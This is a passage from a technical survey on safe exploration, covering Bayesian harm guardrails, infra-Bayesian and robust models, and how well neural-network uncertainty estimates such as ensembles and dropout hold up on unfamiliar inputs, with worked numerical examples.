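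Broadening the class therefore makes the problem worse. If N theories have equal priors, α must be below δ/N, so doubling the class halves this limit. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They acknowledge that simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data the agent has, and suggest that a mentor could help. If the mentor uses setting 7 and nothing burns, that refutes the fire theory without the agent taking the risk.

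Cohen and Hutter's related answer to the small prior is to let the mentor act for a long time first, then use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true theory has reached a posterior of ½ by then, α only needs to be below 0.005, and only clauses of up to about six bits can still block an untried action. This is a large improvement, but the user can see only that some theory has a posterior of ½, not whether that theory is true. A posterior can also settle on a single theory when every theory in the class is wrong.

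Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a small problem with ten actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that belonged to an unknown subset. A reward above a limit caused an explosion and ended the run, so the actions with the highest average reward were also the most dangerous. The 1,024 theories had equal priors and always included the true one. For δ = 0.01, α would have to be below 0.00001.

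With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. The proof gives a strong guarantee only for the values of α at which the guardrail rejected almost all actions, even with a class this small.

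Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because the risk over a run of 25 actions can reach 93%.

### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, meant to predict events without pursuing goals. The paper recommends estimating harm by averaging over all plausible explanations of the data, since a system that commits to a single explanation can be overconfident. Averaging is less cautious than taking the maximum and avoids much of the paralysis, but a true theory with a low posterior can again have too little influence on the estimate.

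Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. Their main theorem is that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm in a coordinated way.

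The 2026 theorem measures safety by the posterior, not by the real world. The 2026 paper states that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. The 2024 bound depended on the class containing the true environment. The 2026 theorem avoids this condition by making a weaker claim, so a user who wants safety in the real world still has to argue for it separately.

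### Whether any class is broad enough

No computer can calculate an exact posterior over all semicomputable models. Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal that practical agents might approximate, but any computable predictor leaves out some computable environment.

Suppose a program computes the agent's predictions exactly, and the environment runs a copy of it to produce whichever of two possible observations the agent considers less likely. After n observations, the agent has given the actual sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, while the true theory gives it a probability of 1. A Bayesian prediction is a weighted average over theories, so if the true theory had a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰, the agent would always give the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰. But after 51 observations, that probability is at most 2⁻⁵¹. The same contradiction arises for any positive prior, so this environment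 cannot be in the agent's class.

An ordinary physical system, such as a radiator, does not run a copy of its controller in order to contradict the controller's predictions. This is a good argument for broad classes in such systems, where the practical difficulty is computing time. The argument is weaker when people or other programs try to anticipate the agent, as competitors and attackers do.

The agent's own computer is also part of the world. If the computer running a heating controller is in the heated room, a complete model of the room must include the computer, its program and therefore the model itself. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, conclude that no class an agent could compute with will contain a complete description of such a world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing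 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the problem for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments. They try to state precisely the failures commonly alleged to occur when AIXI is part of the world it models, and to prove that they do occur.

### Agents that model each other

When several learning agents interact, each should ideally have a prior that gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why it is hard to obtain. An agent that learns about every policy in a class usually has to be more powerful than those policies, so its own policy falls outside the class. If another agent learns in the same way, neither has a correct model of the other.

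The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, illustrates this. One possible class contains the policies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief over this class is also in the class, so two such learners have a grain of truth about each other. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

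Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than p. Programs may query the oracle about themselves, which can create a paradox if a program checks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then does the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs each with probability ½. They use the oracle to construct a class that contains all computable policies and the best responses to beliefs over the class.

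No program can compute a reflective oracle, but one can produce a series of guesses that eventually become correct, without anyone being able to tell when they have. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says reflective oracles provide a very general solution, but that agents based on them still have major limitations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) claims to solve the problem for agents that are part of the world they model, with two constructions, only one of which uses reflective oracles.

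In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) nevertheless describe the grain-of-truth problem as open. They ask for a general and natural class that contains its own learner, and mention the work on reflective oracles only as progress. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a solution, since proving that such a class exists is of limited use to someone who has to build a learner.

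Even a grain of truth does not make learning safe. Leike and colleagues note that when mistakes can be permanent, a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid an action it wrongly believes to be dangerous and never learn otherwise. They also show that if all the agents in an unknown environment use Thompson sampling, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which none can gain much by changing policy. But this works because the agents keep trying things, including actions that a safety constraint would forbid.

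### Models that leave part of the world open

A different response is to stop requiring a complete model of the environment. Fiducioso and colleagues treated sunshine as noise with mean zero. They could instead have used a partial model in which sunshine adds anywhere from 0 to 0.6 °C to the overshoot each day, in any pattern. Such a model would not predict the weather, but it would be correct whenever the effect of sunshine stayed within those limits.

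Kosoy and Pathak use this idea in what they call robust bandits. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary may choose a different distribution from the set each time. The learner's benchmark is the best average reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. If one action earns between 0.5 and 0.9 on average and another between 0.6 and 0.7, the benchmark is 0.6.

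The class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis only has to be right about the limits it states. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this setting and sought regret bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class. For a special case with linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learner whose regret over T trials grows roughly as √T. They also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

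Their result concerns regret, not safety during learning. In the simpler version of their algorithm, the learner first tries any action for which its current estimate allows no outcome, to learn more about it. Otherwise it chooses the action with the best guaranteed reward under an optimistic estimate. A safe-exploration agent would need to be pessimistic about untried actions instead.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, extends Bayesian updating to sets of models. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, the agent averages over possibilities for which it has meaningful probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest.

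Its update rule is designed to keep later choices consistent with the plan the agent would have made in advance. Suppose the agent has seen evidence that had a probability of 90% under model A and only 10% under model B. A new action would give a reward of 1 under A and 0 under B, while the usual action gives 0.3 under both. An agent that ignored the evidence and planned for the worst case would stay with the usual action.

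The infra-Bayesian agent multiplies each model's predicted reward by the probability that the model gave to the evidence. It then adds the reward the model expected from the cases that did not happen. Suppose both models expected an average of 0.5 in those cases:

| Action | Score under A | Score under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
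| Usual | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48 | 0.32 |

The agent takes the new action. Model B is still in the set, but it has less influence because it predicted the evidence badly.

### What the caution costs

Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones on a slot machine with two arms. One arm paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over safe and risky worlds. These are the results for agents that always chose the action that looked best:

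| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing that prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times higher. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

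The experiment does not test what happens when the true environment is outside the class. Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior misspecified, but every agent's class included both safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agent that did badly had the wrong prior over a class that contained the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set left out the trap would have had no reason to avoid it.

In another test, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only that the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second did so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed a probability of at least 0.4, and would have done so however often the first arm gave more reward. They defend this choice because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then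 lower its reward. This justifies caution against an opponent, but a radiator doesn't try to mislead the agent, and an agent that treats it as an opponent gives up useful information.

### A ball around a reference model

Engineers can also express doubt about a model without listing alternatives. They choose a reference model and a radius, and plan for the worst distribution within that radius of it. In robust Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, the agent plans this way against errors in the transition probabilities.

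Suppose the reference model gives the current gains a 0.2% chance of an accident, and the engineer allows any distribution whose probability for any event differs from the reference model's by at most 5 percentage points. The worst case is then 5.2%. If the safety limit is 1%, the agent must reject every setting, including the current gains, because even a setting with no risk under the reference model has a worst case of 5%. A smaller radius would let the agent act, but the engineer would need evidence that the reference model is that accurate at settings nobody has tried.

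Cohen and Hutter make this objection to robust planning methods, which assume that the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. Learning them everywhere would require visiting the failure states that the agent is supposed to avoid. A defender can answer that the engineer may get the radius from physics or similar machines, and that a single number is easier to discuss than a prior over all programs. This answer is convincing where such knowledge exists, much as it was for the slope limit L.

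The choice of distance also affects which environments the ball can contain. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the alternative distribution taken as the truth, is infinite for any alternative that allows something the reference model rules out. If the reference model gives a sticking valve zero probability, no finite radius will bring one into the ball. The 5-point ball does include a valve that sticks up to 5% of the time, but it also includes an equally likely accident at every other setting, so it left the agent with nothing it could safely do.

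## Neural uncertainty estimates away from the training data

A ball around a reference model helps only if its radius reflects how wrong the model could be at untried settings. Many researchers hope to estimate that error from the model itself, and they often use a neural network when the system is too complex for a Gaussian process. Several methods attach an uncertainty estimate to the network's predictions, and some of these estimates tend to rise on unfamiliar inputs. But the estimates alone do not provide the valid confidence set that a safety proof requires.

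### How the methods produce a number

A neural classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r).

The highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. It depends only on the differences between the scores, and the formula does not measure whether the training data included similar inputs.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five or ten, that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. The uncertainty estimate is how much their predictions differ. Three networks might predict overshoots of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 °C at a familiar heater setting, and 0.4, 1.5 and 2.9 °C at an unfamiliar one. The networks can disagree on any input for which the training data don't determine the prediction.

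Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. At prediction time it switches off a random fraction p of the units, rescales the rest, and repeats this many times, using the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. For a single weight w and input x, the average prediction is wx and the standard deviation is |wx|·√(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.2, the spread is half the size of the prediction. The spread doesn't depend directly on the number of readings, so 10 readings and 10,000 readings give the same spread if they lead to the same weight. A full network is more complicated, but the user's choice of p still affects the spread.

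A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights and averages its predictions over the posterior. Exact calculation is impossible for networks of any useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior through a long series of small steps. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) uses this method because its samples approach the exact posterior as the number of steps grows. The resulting uncertainty can reflect whatever the prior and the data together don't determine.

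Distance-aware networks become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. One design puts a Gaussian process on top of the network. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2025) lists this design among the ways to capture epistemic uncertainty. The Gaussian process measures distance between the network's internal features, not between the raw inputs, so it can treat two very different inputs as close if training has made the network insensitive to their differences. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes a related problem called feature collapse, in which internal features become increasingly similar during training and the predictions become overconfident.

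None of these methods can respond to a change in a variable that is missing from the input, such as the outdoor temperature in the example of Fiducioso and colleagues. When the weather turns cold, every member of an ensemble receives the same input and makes the same prediction as before, and a distance-aware network computes a distance of zero from the training data.

### Expected calibration error

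Researchers often check such estimates with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, write it as

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) · |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|,

where B_s is a bin, |B_s| is the number of predictions in it and N is the total number. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions:

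| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |

The ECE is 6.5 percentage points, or 0.065.

A network can have a low ECE without being useful. Ovadia and colleagues note that a network that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

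ECE's bigger weakness for safety is that it is an average over a particular set of cases. Suppose a network predicts with 99% confidence that each of 1,000 actions is safe. Of these, 990 resemble the training data, and 980 of those are safe. The other ten are new kinds of action, and all are unsafe. The accuracy is 98%, so the ECE is only 0.01. An exploring agent would seek out the ten new actions, because it has the most to learn from them.

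### Why confidence can rise with distance

Most networks contain units called ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers with these units assign nearly 100% probability to one class far from their training data in nearly every direction.

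ReLUs divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so a line that runs outward forever must eventually stay in one region. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the class whose score rises fastest eventually leads the others by an ever larger margin. The proof requires these rates to differ, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

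With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the scores. If the gap is half the distance, the confidence is 73% at distance 2 and 99.995% at distance 20. An agent that used such a network to classify actions as safe or unsafe could accept a very distant action as safe at any δ an engineer is likely to choose.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by a constant T, which the user fits on held-out data. With T = 2, the network in this example is 73% confident at distance 4 and 99.995% confident at distance 40, so its confidence rises more slowly but still becomes too high far from the training data.

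In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit's response depends on the distance from one training point and fades to zero as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues show that the gap between two class scores is at most α·exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to the nearest training point, γ sets how fast the response fades and α depends on the trained weights. With α = 10, γ = 1 and two classes, the confidence at distance 3 is at most 50.03%. A Gaussian process's predictions are also uncertain far from its data.

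Another option is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs to a ReLU network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a particular form of this class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that it outweighs all the original classes in a ReLU network far enough from the training data. This directly addresses the overconfidence described in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. But a guarantee about inputs far from the data does little to help an agent whose next action lies just outside its training data.

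The theorem does not apply directly to images either, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues instead measured confidence on unrelated images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kind, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise. They then trained a network to give low confidence on noise and on the images close to it that misled the network most. Confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. It was still 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, so the extra training helped most with images that looked nothing like the original ones.

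### Errors that ensemble members share

Ensembling ReLU classifiers does not remove their overconfidence far from the training data. Far out along a line, each member is almost certain of some class, so the ensemble's average confidence in a class depends on how many members favour it. That average is about 80% if eight out of ten members agree and close to 100% if all ten do.

In regression, ReLU networks eventually extrapolate in straight lines, so ensemble members with different slopes increasingly disagree. This disagreement gives some warning, but it can be far too weak. The earlier heater's overshoot is 0.8 °C up to setting 5 and then rises by 1 °C per setting. If ten networks trained on settings 3 to 5 extrapolate with slopes between −0.05 and 0.05 °C per setting, their predictions at setting 8 lie between 0.65 and 0.95 °C, while the true overshoot is 3.8 °C.

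A simple identity separates the part of the error that disagreement reveals from the part it misses. For squared errors,

average error of the members = variance of their predictions + error of the averaged prediction.

Suppose three networks predict overshoots of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 °C and the true overshoot is 2.5 °C. Their average squared error is 1.717, which is the sum of the variance of their predictions (0.027) and the squared error of their mean prediction (1.69). Disagreement between the networks therefore accounts for less than 2% of the squared error, and the rest comes from the error they share.

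*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the corresponding identity for probabilities and calls the two parts visible and invisible. A limit on what the architecture can represent adds to the invisible part because it affects every ensemble member, and so does a gap in the training data that leads all members to the same wrong conclusion.

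### When nearly exact Bayesian averaging fails

One might expect a Bayesian network to do better, because it averages over every setting of the weights that fits the data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to approximate the posterior of such networks closely, and examines them under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

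On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, a Bayesian network with one of the priors did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten conventional networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

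Images of handwritten digits usually have black corners, with a pixel value of zero. A Bayesian neural network multiplies a corner pixel's weight by zero in every training image, so the data contain no information about that weight and its posterior is the same as its prior. If fog turns the corners grey, the network multiplies the grey values by random draws from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. Conventional training penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused weight towards zero, so a conventionally trained network ignores the corners. Izmailov and colleagues trace the wider problem to linear dependencies among the inputs, of which the black corners are a special case.

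Ignoring such an input is not always right, as the heater example shows. Suppose the network receives the outdoor temperature, recorded as its difference from +5 °C, and every training day is at +5 °C. The input is then zero throughout training, just like a corner pixel. With a penalty on large weights, all members of an ensemble learn to ignore the input, so their predictions agree on a day at −5 °C. Without the penalty, the weights on this input keep their different random starting values, so the predictions may differ. A Bayesian neural network keeps its prior over these weights, so its predictions also become less certain.

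This random variation is a useful warning in the heater example, though it is a nuisance for the image classifier. The training data isn't enough to determine whether the inputs that never varied matter. Izmailov and colleagues propose priors that keep the weights small in the directions where the training inputs didn't vary. These priors make the image classifier more accurate, but they would also weaken the warning in the heater example. The 44% figure measures accuracy, so it does not establish that the Bayesian network was overconfident on the pixelated photographs.

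### The benchmark of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under increasing shift. For their main image tests, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set with known correct labels.

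These are their calibration errors. The upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of the 80 versions reached or exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
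| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration and accuracy worsened for every method as the shift increased, but much less so for ensembles. Most of the benefit came from the first five members. Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles did better simply because they contain more units. They doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no improvement under medium or strong shift.

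Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images and under slight shift, but its advantage shrank as the distortion grew. In a test on advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones. Temperature scaling had a median calibration error of 0.113 in this test, compared with 0.097 for no correction. The ensemble's error was 0.100, so its advantage on images did not carry over to this measure, although it did better on most others.

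The ranking also changed with the size of the problem. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on unshifted images and the best under strong shift, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger data sets. They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten kinds of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other kinds in testing. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

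The results are good evidence for choosing an ensemble over a single network, but much weaker evidence for a safety guarantee. On the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the ensemble's confidence was off by an average of at least 11 percentage points, while safe exploration typically allows a 1% chance of failure over a whole run.

### Image classifiers and learned dynamics models since then

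Researchers still describe image classifiers as overconfident. Capelli and colleagues write that the confidence of modern networks is poorly calibrated and that recalibration becomes less reliable when data are scarce. Their method compares the pattern of activity across several layers of a trained network with the typical pattern for the predicted class, and lowers the confidence score when the two do not match. They report better results than earlier methods on two network designs. The score will not drop for an unfamiliar input that the network processes like a familiar image.

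Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, likewise attributes overconfident predictions on unfamiliar data to current models' inability to manage uncertainty. Her networks assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, so a network can put weight on "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. When she rotated a handwritten 3, the estimated uncertainty stayed low up to about 30 degrees in either direction and rose beyond that. This is the desired response to a visible change of a known kind, but it is weaker evidence about changes that a method's developer did not think to test.

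Learned dynamics models predict the next state of a system from its current state and the agent's action. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version, an ensemble of networks that each predict a bell curve for the next state. The width of each curve represents randomness in the system, and disagreement between the curves represents lack of data. Each network trains on a different random resample of the data, which adds some variety to their predictions.

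In their example, the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error are both low near the training data and higher further away. Planning tends to exploit a model's errors, so they use the model only where disagreement stays below a threshold. They state that disagreement is a good indicator of error "assuming sufficient model capacity", and they also assume that the ensemble is unbiased inside the trusted region. If all the members make the same mistake there, neither assumption holds and the threshold gives no protection.

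A dynamics ensemble's uncertainty estimates can also be too large. A common method simulates long sequences by picking a random ensemble member at each step, which mixes the members' disagreement with the randomness of the system. In a simple test by Frauenknecht and colleagues, the simulated paths spread out much more than the real ones. Overestimating uncertainty reduces performance but is less dangerous than underestimating it.

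### Does disagreement disappear as models grow?

Kirsch reports that ensemble disagreement shrinks as networks become wider. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Wider networks disagreed less on the digits and on pictures of clothing, which they had never seen, while accuracy on the digits hardly changed.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may contain many partial predictors and average them internally, so that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. Averaging would reduce the disagreement between members because most of the individual differences cancel. For example, if 24 independent networks are split into two groups of 12, the variance between the group averages is a twelfth of the variance between single networks. In support of this explanation, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide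 network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. He acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

Unfamiliar inputs can remain easy to recognize even when disagreement falls. In Kirsch's test with digits and clothing, wider networks were slightly better at telling the two apart, although disagreement fell on both. Suppose a narrow ensemble has a disagreement of 0.10 on familiar inputs and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, and a wide ensemble has 0.01 and 0.05. Both rank the inputs correctly, but an agent that stops whenever disagreement exceeds 0.2 would stop on unfamiliar inputs only with the narrow ensemble. The evidence for photographs is less favourable. When Kirsch compared averages of larger groups of networks trained on CIFAR-10, detection of house numbers became worse, and he cites another group's study that found a significant deterioration for wider networks on the same photographs.

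Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement changes with model size in language models. They made 72 comparisons of public models on web text from August 2026 and added 35 settings of small models they trained themselves. Disagreement fell gradually, in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ lay between 0.08 and 0.20. Ten times as many weights therefore meant 17 to 37% less disagreement.

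The error that the members shared fell faster than their disagreement as the models grew. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate exponents of 0.276 for shared error and 0.118 for disagreement in the Qwen models, so a tenfold increase in size would cut shared error by 47% and disagreement by 24%. On these figures, disagreement reveals a larger share of the error as the total error shrinks, which is a more encouraging picture than Kirsch's. The size of this share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is.

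They also tested whether disagreement is higher where predictions are less accurate. To do this, they measured how far each smaller model's predictions were from those of a larger reference model. Among the larger public models, disagreement was a better guide to this distance than a single model's own uncertainty. The test can't detect mistakes that the reference model shares.

Disagreement was also higher on unfamiliar material, such as musical notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs, than on web text, though it still fell as model size increased. A fixed threshold would therefore become less sensitive each time an engineer moved to a larger model, and she would have to reset it.

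Training several large models from scratch is expensive, but cheaper ensembles lose much of the variety among their members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that members that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would have, and that members that share the first nine-tenths lose about 82%. Another popular method, LoRA, keeps the shared model fixed and trains only small additions to it. It reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with full training from the same point.

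Adding a training penalty to encourage variety among ensemble members does not solve the problem. In one experiment, it increased disagreement mainly by making the individual members worse.

For some models, the members of an ensemble can agree completely while important uncertainty remains. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for predictors that learn across many tasks and then adapt to a new one from a few examples. Suppose an ensemble of such predictors trains on thousands of heaters, half of which have a sticking valve. For a new heater without any readings, the best prediction is a 50% chance of a sticking valve. With enough training, every member predicts 50%, so disagreement is zero. An engineer still doesn't know whether the new heater's valve sticks, even though a single inspection could tell her.

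### Pretrained models and recalibration

Although larger models look worse on some measures, Kirsch cites earlier work in which the quality of uncertainty estimates, including calibration, generally improved with model size. Averaging inside a wide network could explain this too, since it would improve the final predictions while hiding the differences among those being averaged.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite several studies that found pretrained language models well calibrated. They also tested this by recalibrating 45 public models. The correction improved average prediction loss by less than 0.34%, so the models had little miscalibration of the kind it could remove. But an average over a large body of text could hide poor calibration on rare or unfamiliar material.

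Ovadia and colleagues point out that users who have labelled data from the new conditions can correct the model's confidence directly. Suppose an image classifier gives 95% confidence to 100 pictures from a new camera and gets 80 of them right. The user can lower the confidence to 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is a strong remedy in medicine or quality control, where a specialist can label old cases without putting anyone at risk.

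In safe exploration, an agent usually has to try an action to get a label for it, and showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. Recalibration can therefore help when the agent has past records from similar machines or is in a region it has already explored, but it cannot certify that the first step into a new region is safe.

### Telling a poor approximation from a wrong class

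When a neural estimate fails, an engineer needs to know whether the computer approximated the posterior badly, the prior was unsuitable, or the class of networks could not represent the truth. Experiments can separate these causes if they change one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Poor approximation | Keep the network and the prior, and compute the posterior more accurately | The failure disappears |
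| Unsuitable prior | Look for other weights in the same network that predict well on the shifted data | Such weights exist, but the accurate posterior still predicts badly |
| Network too small | Enlarge the network and keep the same inputs and data | The error shared by ensemble members falls |
| Missing input | Add the input and collect data in which it varies | Predictions improve where a larger network did not help |

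The prior was clearly unsuitable for the pixelated photographs. A conventional network with the same architecture as the Bayesian one predicted much better, so the model class contained good weights. Izmailov and colleagues use this argument to distinguish their result from misspecification of the class. In their tests, methods that took less computation and approximated the posterior less closely often did better under distribution shift. The good record of ensembles is therefore not evidence that they approximate the posterior well.

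The language-model results fit the third row, because the shared error shrinks as the networks grow. Ovadia and colleagues' test with doubled filters gave the opposite result, so a lack of capacity probably did not cause the poor calibration of their individual image networks.

The first experiment has a weakness too, because its sampling runs may have been too short. According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), sampling methods of this type give good samples after enough steps, but no one can be sure that a particular run has taken enough. Izmailov and colleagues ran one series of 100 iterations for each network and discarded the first ten. Their explanation does not depend on the length of the run, because they prove that the exact posterior of a weight on an always-black pixel equals its prior.

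A researcher can also rule out a wrong class by generating artificial data from a network with weights drawn from the prior. The class and the prior are then correct, so any systematic miscalibration over many such data sets must come from the approximation. But the result does not show how well calibrated the estimates would be on a real machine, where the class may also be wrong. The other experiments need outcomes from the shifted inputs. Researchers have these for stored photographs, but an agent deciding whether to try a new dial setting has not yet seen the outcome.

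## Safe reinforcement learning with learned models, and why planning seeks out their errors

SafeOpt's proof derives a valid confidence set from a kernel and a norm bound. Nobody has a comparable derivation for a neural network trained on a robot's data, so researchers who want both a network and a guarantee assume that the learned model is calibrated and prove safety from that assumption. In practice, they use an ensemble of networks. The agent then plans with the learned model, and the planner tends to pick plans whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

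### A calibrated model and a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues prove their guarantee for an algorithm called SOOPER. In episode n, the agent's model gives a prediction μ_n(s, a) of the next state after action a in state s, and an uncertainty σ_n(s, a). The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_n(s, a) for all states s, actions a and episodes n,

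where f is the true dynamics. The agent also starts with a policy prior, which is a cautious policy from a simulator or old data (and not a probability distribution, despite the name). Wendl and colleagues assume that this policy keeps the expected cost within a budget d under every model that the agent considers plausible at the start.

Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's current policy proposes an action.
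2. The agent estimates the future cost of taking this action and following the prior policy from then on. It adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode.
3. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.
4. After the episode, the agent retrains its model on all the data so far.
5. It trains a new policy on simulated runs inside the model. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the new policy earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

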